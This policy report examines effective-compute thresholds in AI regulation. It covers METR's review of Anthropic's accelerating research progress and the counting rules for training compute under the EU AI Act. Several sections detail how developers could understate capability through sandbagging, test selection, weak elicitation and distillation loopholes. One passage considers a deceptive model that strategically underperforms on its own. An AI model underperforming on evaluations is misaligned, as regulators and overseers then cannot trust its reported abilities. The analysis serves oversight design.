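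The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) can be met in two ways. The company's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and likely to lead to still faster progress. The company must compare the new rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

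Anthropic's policy now mentions effective compute only in a footnote, as an illustration. Anthropic explains that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and that doubling the rate of progress would make it about 81-fold. The policy does not require anyone to calculate this figure.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a threshold based on speed, but a more demanding one. AI self-improvement counts as critical if, for example, a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

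### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders have examined a company's rate of progress in detail at least once. From August to October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Its findings appeared on 5 November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

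The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The company's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and normal growth is the ninefold a year in Anthropic's footnote, then 1.9 times the normal rate would be 65-fold growth a year, with an interval of 27-fold to 470-fold. The data support the claim that progress accelerated, but they are not precise enough to establish whether its rate doubled.

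The result also depends on models that the public cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and that METR attributed its own higher figure to including new unreleased models.

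METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look more like an acceleration. However, automating more of the research could speed progress up further.

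METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact it and, as thezvi reports, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean readers must trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see. They are still better placed than in 2024, when they had only Anthropic's own judgement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's effective compute.

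METR's access also allowed it to challenge the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR then reviewed the August report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

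### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe these risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, Zinner reports, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it had not based this decision on what it had observed from current models.

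The day before, Anthropic had said in documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the company can expect progress to double even if no existing model could cause the doubling.

Benchmark results confirm the trend only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that uses expectations can act sooner. But its decision is harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR said that redactions had prevented it from communicating some material, including forecasts for future models.

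It is also unclear what the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of any Risk Report that is significantly redacted and covers "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no existing model has, the policy could be read to mean that the requirement does not yet apply.

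### Reporting compute efficiency

Developers could make the rate of progress easier to follow by regularly reporting their compute efficiency, which is how much compute they need to reach a fixed level of performance. If a company needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some score last year and 2.5 × 10^24 this year, its efficiency has improved fourfold. Effective compute combines such improvements with growth in spending, so reporting efficiency separately helps show whether research itself is speeding up.

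A faster rise in efficiency would not prove that AI caused it, because a company might also have hired more researchers or run more experiments. The figure would also depend on the benchmark and the scale of training (see the previous section), and a gain at last year's level of performance might not carry over to the frontier. Confidentiality would be another obstacle. METR saw historical data on Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, but thezvi notes that even the detailed description of the data METR used was redacted. A regulator could receive such figures in confidence, but the public would still have to rely on someone else's reading of them.

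### Does any law use effective compute?

No law appears to use effective compute as a trigger. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both count physical operations. But a company's own trigger could gain legal force indirectly, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company's framework included a trigger based on a fourfold increase in effective compute, California could enforce it. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable in this way.

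The EU has another way to account for better algorithms. Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

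Better chips make each operation cheaper, so more developers can afford to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, but a given number of operations still produces the same model. Better algorithms, unlike better chips, let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations, which is the problem effective compute was meant to solve.

The Commission can lower the threshold as methods become more efficient, but this corrects for the change only on average. If methods had become four times as efficient since the EU set the threshold, the Commission could lower it to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the new methods would then be covered, as it should be, but so would one that used the same amount with the old methods and built a much weaker model. Measuring effective compute would distinguish between the two. The advantage of physical compute is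 that neither developer could change its figure by doing badly on a test.

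## How could a developer manipulate its effective-compute figure?

Doing badly on a test is the most direct way to lower an effective-compute figure, because the test result is the only fact about a new model that enters the conversion formula. Larsen, who would rather base rules on benchmark scores, conceded that developers can game a benchmark more easily than a count of FLOP, but replied that effective compute has the same weakness. Step by step, the argument runs:

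1. A model's effective compute depends on its performance on a chosen benchmark.
2. A developer can make a model do badly on that benchmark.
3. The model can still be broadly more capable than its predecessors.
4. A developer can therefore report almost no growth in effective compute while its models become much more capable.

Heim and Koessler argue that a company could design a model that scores badly on a test but keeps the abilities the test is meant to measure. It could also pick the evaluations that suit it, or hold a model back during testing, which researchers often call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler think the risk depends on the measure used to calculate the effective-compute figure, and that loss is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score.

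There is no public evidence that a developer has deliberately lowered its effective-compute figure, and the three companies that used effective-compute triggers have since dropped them. This section describes what could happen if a company or legislature adopted one again.

### Can a model fail the test and keep its abilities?

An effective-compute figure depends by definition on a benchmark, and there is little doubt that the developer can control the result. The developer builds the model and, under the company policies described above, also ran the test and converted the result into the figure. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts experiments showing that language models can underperform selectively.

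The claim in this argument most likely to be wrong is that the model stays capable. Cedar, the imaginary developer that trained a weaker model to avoid regulation, would also report a low figure, but that figure would be accurate. A developer isn't evading regulation if its model underperforms because it has lost real abilities. Dogwood, the developer that manipulated its accounts, would need its model to score as low as Cedar's while keeping its abilities.

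The model might keep the tested ability but not show it during the test, in which case the score is false. Or it might lack the tested ability but be good at other things. Whether that is evasion depends on why the regulator chose the test. If the test measures skill at designing pathogens, a model that lacks the skill is safer in that respect, and its low figure is accurate. If the regulator uses graduate-level science questions as a stand-in for dangerous abilities in general, a model could do poorly on them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

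Abilities are not easy to separate like this, since pretrained models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. However, the developers of the models that Ruan and colleagues compared had no reason to do badly on any of the tests, and the correlation might not hold if a developer had such a reason. InstructGPT's training greatly improved instruction-following but did not improve many other scores, which shows that one ability can change a lot on its own. Lowering one ability without harming related ones may be harder than raising one, though.

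A developer that sells its model would lose sales if the model scored low on a well-known benchmark, because customers look at benchmark scores too. It could test a weaker version than the one it sells, but outsiders who ran the same test on the product might notice the difference in scores.

Unreleased models have no customers or outside testers. Some of the evidence that Anthropic's progress had accelerated came from such models, and thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Larsen's third premise is therefore most plausible for models that a company keeps for its own use.

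### How small a drop is enough?

Performance improves slowly with compute, so a small drop in performance produces a large drop in effective compute. Under the scaling law for loss, multiplying compute by K divides the part of the loss above the floor by K^b. To hide the increase in compute, a developer has to multiply that part of the loss by K^b.

If b is 0.05, hiding a fourfold increase requires a rise of 7.2% (4^0.05 ≈ 1.072). Published exponents for transformers tend to be higher. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 and cite another study that found 0.154, which would require rises of 14% and 24% respectively.

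These percentages apply only to the part of the loss above the floor, which is a small share of a large model's loss. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' curve to the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier examples gives a loss of 2.26, of which 1.9 is the floor and 0.36 is the part above it. The models they trained were far smaller, so these numbers are only illustrative. On this curve, hiding a fourfold increase would require raising the total loss by 0.05, to 2.31.

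Ordinary tuning can make a difference of similar size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) reduced a small model's loss from 3.298 to 3.263 by adjusting a few training settings, though the same tuning would probably change a frontier model's loss by less.

Suppose that the log-odds of a correct answer on a benchmark rise by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute, a somewhat flatter curve than the one used so far. A fourfold increase then adds log₁₀4 ≈ 0.60 to the log-odds, and a developer hiding it would have to lower them by the same amount. A model that should score 70% would have to drop to 56%, but one that should score 95% would have to drop only to 91%, which means about eight more wrong answers on a test of 200 questions. If those questions were a random sample from a larger pool, chance alone would often move the score by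 three questions either way.

| Measure | Response to compute | Change that hides a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Loss above the floor | b = 0.05 | up 7.2% |
| Loss above the floor | b = 0.093 | up 14% |
| Loss above the floor | b = 0.154 | up 24% |
| Benchmark score | log-odds rise by 1 per tenfold increase | 70% to 56%, or 95% to 91% |
| Benchmark score | odds quadruple per tenfold increase | 70% to 50%, or 95% to 89% |

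The flatter the curve of loss against compute, the less a developer has to misstate its loss to change its effective-compute figure by a given amount. Flat curves also magnify honest mistakes. An error of 1% in the loss above the floor changes effective compute by about 11% when the curve's exponent b is 0.093 and by 22% when b is 0.05. A regulator who found a discrepancy of this size could not easily tell whether it was manipulation or an honest mistake.

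Hiding even one fourfold increase in effective compute could matter. Larsen warns that a single such increase might give a model powerful abilities that the smaller model lacked entirely.

### What "reference performance" can mean

So far the developer has weakened only the new model. But a phrase such as "lowering the reference performance" could mean making the new model do badly on the reference benchmark, making the older models behind the reference curve look weak, or understating the last-assessed model, which is the baseline from which a rule measures growth. These acts shift the measure in different directions. The growth cap in the table limits a new model's figure to some multiple of the last-assessed model's.

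| What the developer weakens | Effect on the measure | Fixed threshold | Reassessment after a set increase | Growth cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model's score | Its effective compute falls | Developer gains: it stays below for longer | Developer gains: reassessment comes later | Developer gains: it can keep training |
| Older models behind the reference curve | The new model's effective compute rises | Developer loses: it crosses sooner | No effect if both figures use the same curve and its slope is unchanged; developer loses if only the new model's figure uses the weakened curve | Same as for reassessment |
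| Last-assessed model's score | Measured growth rises; the new model's own figure stays the same | No effect | Developer loses: reassessment comes sooner | Developer loses: it has less room to grow |

A developer trying to avoid duties therefore wants a low score only for the new model. It wants the reference models to score well and the last-assessed model to have as high an effective-compute figure as possible. Suppose the last-assessed model has a true effective compute of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the new one has four times as much. If the developer overstated the old model's figure by 50%, the new model would appear to have only 2.7 times as much, even if the developer tested the new model perfectly.

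Changing the reference curve between assessments can have the same effect. If the first figure came from a badly tuned reference method and the second from one tuned to be twice as efficient, a true fourfold increase would look like a twofold one. The developer could accurately describe the change as an improvement in its methods. A regulator would have to recalculate the old figure on the new curve to see the full increase.

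A past rate of progress can serve as a baseline, just as the last-assessed model does. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at a doubled rate of progress, which means about 81-fold growth in a year if normal growth is ninefold. If the company had measured its past growth as twelvefold instead, the same test would require 144-fold growth. A company that wanted to avoid this threshold would therefore benefit from a high estimate of its past progress.

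### Weak reference models

Making the reference models look weak raises a developer's effective-compute figure, so it doesn't help anyone avoid a duty. But it does help people who want to advertise progress, and they often publish the comparisons. An established developer might also gain if it helped draw up an official curve, because higher figures would push smaller competitors over a threshold that it had already passed.

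Research on optimizers shows how easily this bias arises. An optimizer is the procedure for adjusting a model's parameters at each step of training, and most developers have long used one called AdamW. Many papers have proposed replacements and reported that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. They fitted a curve to AdamW's losses, used it to find how much training data AdamW would need to match each alternative, and divided that by the amount the alternative had used. This is the effective-compute calculation with training data in place of compute.

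Several of the earlier papers ran AdamW with the learning rate (which sets the size of the adjustments) from OpenAI's published recipe for GPT-3. Changing that setting made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, so a new optimizer with no advantage could have looked twice as efficient. Against well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and that fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. According to a fitted curve, Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

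Careful researchers can make this mistake too. The team that reported a twofold speedup from an optimizer called Sophia did tune AdamW's learning rate. But their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia in models below half a billion parameters.

A twofold error of this kind in a reference curve would double the effective compute of every newer model. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model's figure would rise from about 1.4 × 10^26 to 2.9 × 10^26. Wen and colleagues worked with small models and studied only one component of training, so the error in a real reference curve could be smaller or larger.

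The effect of tuning could well be larger for a method nobody uses any more. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how best to scale up LSTMs, and they accept that an extensive search for better settings might improve the LSTM curve. Finding the best way to scale transformers took the field years. A reference curve for an abandoned method therefore depends partly on how hard people have tried to make that method work.

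Even a choice between two respectable reference models can change the estimate. In their work on a combined benchmark scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best algorithms were improving eightfold a year when they used Meta's first Llama models as the reference (95% confidence interval 6 to 10) and fourfold when they used Llama 2 (3 to 6).

An evaluator might try to avoid reference models by multiplying the published gains for each technique that a new model uses. Gundlach and colleagues tested this shortcut on the changes that separate a modern transformer from an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement, so the shortcut would have overstated effective compute by a factor of almost three.

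### Why concealment has to grow

Understating every model's effective compute by the same factor does not hide growth from one model to the next. If a developer reports a third of the true figure for both the last-assessed model and the new one, the ratio between them is still correct. Understating by a constant factor helps the developer only against a fixed threshold, and in this example only until a model's true figure reaches three times that threshold.

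To hide growth, a developer has to understate each new model's effective compute by more than the last. Suppose a rule requires a new assessment after a fourfold increase, and each generation of models really has six times the effective compute of the one before. If the developer hides enough of the first increase to avoid an assessment, the rule keeps measuring growth from the old model, and the next generation really has 36 times that model's effective compute. The table assumes that the old model scored 50% and that log-odds rise by 1 per tenfold increase in compute.

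| Generation after the last assessment | True growth | Understatement needed | True score | Score at which the trigger applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 times | 1.5 times | 69% | 65% |
| Second | 36 times | 9 times | 83% | 65% |
| Third | 216 times | 54 times | 91% | 65% |

The developer needs to hide about four percentage points of the model's test score in the first generation and about 27 in the third. If it sells the third model, anyone who runs the test on that model can see the difference. Stopping the manipulation is also awkward, because the first accurate result would show 216-fold growth in effective compute all at once.

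A separate time limit, like the six-month one that Anthropic used, would interrupt this process, but its effect depends on which figure goes on record. If an assessment after the second generation establishes that model's true figure, the developer has to understate the third model's by a factor of only 1.5 to avoid another assessment, but the second model has at least been properly examined. If the assessment fails to correct the falsely low figure, the developer can report almost 16 times the original figure for the third model without triggering another assessment. That would mean understating the true figure by a factor of 13.5, which is a harder deception.

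A developer can therefore hide a single step fairly easily, but would find it difficult to keep up the concealment for public models. It could also avoid this problem by choosing a test on which its models improve slowly.

### Choosing the test and the moment

A developer can lower its effective-compute figure without changing the model by choosing a favourable test. For example, the gain from GPT-4o to o1-high would barely show up in loss, but on both GPQA Diamond and MATH it counted as well over a fourfold increase in effective compute. A developer facing a rule triggered by a fourfold increase would prefer to use loss, and could defend that choice by arguing that loss is smooth and well understood.

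Larsen expects comparisons to become harder as AI systems become more varied, because a new system might reason better than its predecessor but recall facts less well. A test of factual knowledge could then show no progress.

A developer that combines several tests can choose how to weight them. The public scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, converted with the same illustrative curve as before, implied a 5.9-fold increase on coding and a 1.8-fold increase on science. With equal weights, the geometric average is 3.3-fold, below a fourfold trigger. The average reaches fourfold only if coding gets about two-thirds of the weight. Either weighting is defensible, so it would be hard to catch a developer that calculated both averages before choosing. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this.

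Measuring the pace of progress across the whole field allows the same freedom. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, so a company that wanted to deny the acceleration could truthfully cite the fourth. It could also lower its estimate by leaving out its newest models. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than Anthropic's own because it included newer unreleased models, though in that case the difference came from data that arrived later.

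A developer could also choose when to measure. A measurement taken during pretraining, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) envisaged, leaves out later gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A developer could test a model just before reasoning training, report less than fourfold growth, and then gain more than fourfold from that training without changing the reported figure. Anthropic's six-month condition guarded against this.

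A test in the middle of pretraining can also mislead. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse as the rate fell. They recommend comparing only finished models. A reference curve fitted to finished models will usually give too low a figure for an unfinished one, which has yet to benefit from the rest of its training. Early testing is legitimate because it can give warning before a model is complete, but an early result should not replace the final one.

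### Weak elicitation

A developer can also lower the figure without changing the model or the test, by making little effort to elicit good answers. Davidson and colleagues' survey suggests that leaving out step-by-step reasoning alone could hide more than a fourfold increase in effective compute on many benchmarks.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required serious elicitation only in the second of two stages, the comprehensive assessment. At that stage, Anthropic had to test versions without safety training, reduce refusals, fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and consider what a realistic attacker could add. A less demanding preliminary assessment determined whether the second stage took place. The policy stated that "no further testing is necessary" if the preliminary result was below the trigger, but it set no comparable elicitation standard for the preliminary tests. Weak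 elicitation in those tests could therefore prevent the comprehensive assessment, unless the six-month condition or the Responsible Scaling Officer required it.

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions through safety training may score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, because the evaluator marks each refusal as a wrong answer. This training is useful and may well make ordinary users safer. But the model still contains the knowledge, and someone who stole the model could train the refusals away. The low score would therefore be misleading for a rule concerned with theft, even though the developer didn't intend to mislead anyone.

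Giving the new and old models identical prompts does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. A prompt that engineers refined for last year's model may suit this year's less well, and using it for both would then understate growth. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with optimizers, which can need very different settings. The best value of one setting was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so using a single value for both would handicap at least one of them.

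### Intent, neglect and the model itself

An evaluator who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the developer arranged it, tested carelessly or did not know that the model was holding back. In every case, a model that should have had a full assessment does not get one, but the developer's responsibility differs, and so does the likely pattern of errors. Careless testing can affect old and new models alike, and some of its errors then cancel when a rule compares them, whereas a developer trying to avoid a growth trigger will concentrate the error on the new model.

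Deliberate underperformance means keeping a model's score below what it can achieve in order to affect a decision. Anthropic disclosed that step-by-step reasoning was missing from some of its earlier evaluations, but on the available evidence this does not meet that definition. METR similarly treated the flaws in the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report, such as its sample size and framing, as failures of analytical rigour. Flaws like these are a reason to distrust a result, but showing that someone wanted it to be wrong takes further evidence.

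Some cases fall between carelessness and deceit. A company may know that better elicitation would probably push a model over the trigger and decide not to do it. It doesn't have to falsify a score or instruct the model to fail. A rule that punished only false statements would allow this, and would even give the company a reason not to find out how well the model could score. One sign would be less effort on the regulatory test than on the scores the company advertises, such as a single short prompt for the first and long reasoning with carefully chosen prompts for the second. This would not prove intent, since different teams often run the two kinds of test, but the company ought to be able to explain it.

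Heim and Koessler also consider the possibility that a deceptive model strategically underperforms on its own. The developer could then follow the rule honestly, use good prompts and still report too low a figure. Because the developer would believe the score, it might choose weak safeguards, and penalties for dishonest reporting would not help.

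## Is a count of physical FLOP harder to manipulate?

A model that holds back during a test can lower its effective compute, but not the number of operations used to train it. To report a lower number, a developer must falsify its records or rely on a rule that excludes some operations.

A large increase in physical compute is also harder to hide. To hide a fourfold increase, a developer has to conceal three-quarters of its operations, whereas hiding the same increase in effective compute might take only eight more wrong answers on a 200-question test. Honest mistakes matter less too, because a 1% error in counting operations changes the total by only 1%. A developer like Cedar, which actually uses fewer operations, usually ends up with a weaker model.

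### Two estimates of the same training run

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. In language-model training it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for the results of earlier steps. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If a cluster of that size ran for 64 days (5.53 × 10^6 seconds) at 40% utilisation, it would perform:

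16,384 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (5.53 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The parameter-based method is the rule of thumb from the start of this report, where it gave the same figure for a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

An auditor would ask the developer for both estimates and divide one by the other. Across 23 models with enough public information, Erben and colleagues found an average gap of a factor of 1.4. They regard a factor of two as normal and would treat a factor of more than ten as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. Smaller gaps often have innocent causes. For example, the rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, while a fuller calculation that allows for long texts gives about 4.06 × 10^25. An auditor who assumes the wrong number format will make a bigger error, of about a factor of two, because chips work about twice as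 fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

Suppose Dogwood reports 9 × 10^24 operations from the parameter formula, but an estimate from its cluster's logs gives 3.6 × 10^25. That fourfold gap is more than ordinary disagreement between the two methods would explain, but it isn't large enough to prove anything. The auditor would have to ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Dogwood might reply that they were running failed experiments or generating training data, and whether that answer is acceptable depends on the counting rules.

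Erben and colleagues suggest averaging the two estimates to decide whether a model is over a threshold. Their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. For estimates of 6 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.2 × 10^24, just under it.

### What the comparison cannot catch

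Both estimates rely on information from the developer, so a company that invents a consistent set of figures will pass. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing the two methods cannot detect this kind of fraud. A regulator needs evidence from someone other than the developer to detect it.

Cloud companies are the obvious source of independent figures, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. A developer could also split its training between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. A regulator could also estimate compute from electricity use. Employees can tell the regulator when a developer's figures are false, and the EU's whistleblower rules protect them when they do. A map of large computing clusters could also help the regulator find undeclared training runs.

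Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This audit uses the same calculation as effective compute. It would flag Alder, which has a better training method, as well as Dogwood, so a flag can justify questions but not a penalty.

### Which operations belong to the model?

A developer can report a lower count without lying if the rules let it leave out some operations. The AI Act's total includes computing for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training material written by another model or by an earlier version of the same one.

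The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in the details. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission dates them to 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026, so there may be a later revision.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose stricter rules. Their seven principles are:

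1. Count all the computing and technical costs of the project that produced the model.
2. Leave out what other people spent on resources that they released openly and the developer obtained for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
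6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly.

The sixth principle is meant to stop developers from trading one measure for the other. Human-written text is expensive but takes no computing, while model-written text is cheap but takes many operations. If a threshold counted only spending or only operations, a developer could stay under it by using the kind of text that adds less to that count.

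If developers may exclude the compute used to train publicly available models, one could release a half-finished model, download it again and leave out all the compute it had used so far. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count the compute used for a developer's own releases from, for example, the previous six months.

| Computing used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
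|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning only for safety | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Does not count if other models could use the data | Counts |
| Training a separate teacher or reward model | Does not count | Usually does not count | Counts |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

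Much of the disagreement is about what the figure is for. Erben and colleagues want it to indicate what the final model can do. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the best, that model is probably only a little better than the average of the ten, so counting all ten runs would greatly overstate its capability. Casper and colleagues are more worried about manipulation, because exempting experiments gives a developer a reason to label as much of its work as possible as experiments. They would rather count too much and make the developer justify each exemption in its report.

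Casper and colleagues would exempt safety training so that the rules do not discourage it. Erben and colleagues would count it, because it is often hard to tell whether a technique makes a model safer, more capable or both. The argument for counting it seems stronger when large amounts of computing are involved. Fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests normally uses too few operations to affect whether the model crosses a threshold, so an exemption would do little for honest developers and might help dishonest ones.

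In reinforcement learning, a count that covers only the learning step can miss most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting just the learning would leave out more than 99% of the operations. The imbalance is smaller for language models. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a developer generates ten answers for each one it uses, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six of learning. The European Commission would count the compute used to generate all ten answers, but not the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the answers.

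Combining models raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one sparse model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP, because joining models mostly pools abilities the models already have. They acknowledged that a developer could hide operations this way, but knew of no evidence that this would become common.

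Even when it is clear what compute to include, the Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The company must document its assumptions, so an auditor can at least check whether they all bias the estimate in the same direction.

### A teacher and a student

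The most important dispute is probably about distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student". The student can learn from text the teacher generates, or from the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which provides more information than the correct token alone.

The developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier examples could use it as a teacher to train a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training the student would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the teacher's training counts as well, the total is 4.2 × 10^25, more than four times the threshold.

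The teacher also has to process or generate every token it teaches, which takes about two operations for each of its 400 billion parameters. For all 15 trillion tokens, that adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice as much as training the student.

| What counts | Total FLOP | EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Student's training and running the teacher | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above |
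| Student's training and teacher's training | 4.2 × 10^25 | Above |
| All of these | 5.4 × 10^25 | Above |

The Commission excludes the teacher's training but includes the operations that generate private synthetic data. The student would therefore probably exceed the threshold if the teacher helped with all the tokens, but it would stay below if the teacher helped with fewer than about 4.6 trillion. The developer could also publish the teacher's text, because the Commission does not count the generation of publicly accessible data. That would remove up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the total without changing the student, though competitors could then use the text too.

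Under another part of the guidelines, the student could count as a later version of its teacher and share its status. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from a large pretraining run as the same model, and mentions distillation as one reason why it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. That reading is hard to reconcile with excluding the teacher's training from the student's compute, as a developer with a student just below the threshold would certainly point out.

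*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that trains a large teacher model, never releases it, and sells only the student model. The guidelines partly address this, because a model can count as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product. It is unclear whether teaching another model qualifies.

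Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher is over the threshold, or it could set a threshold ten times lower for models trained with the help of others, which in the EU would be 10^24 FLOP. Either remedy would cover the example student. But a teacher may have many students, and the first remedy would give a student small enough to run on a phone the same duties as its teacher. The lower threshold avoids this, but the tenfold figure is close to the top of the range for many of these techniques. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times. At that rate, the example student would perform like an ordinary model trained with about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's usual threshold, but the lower threshold would also cover many weaker students that perform like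 ordinary models below the usual one.

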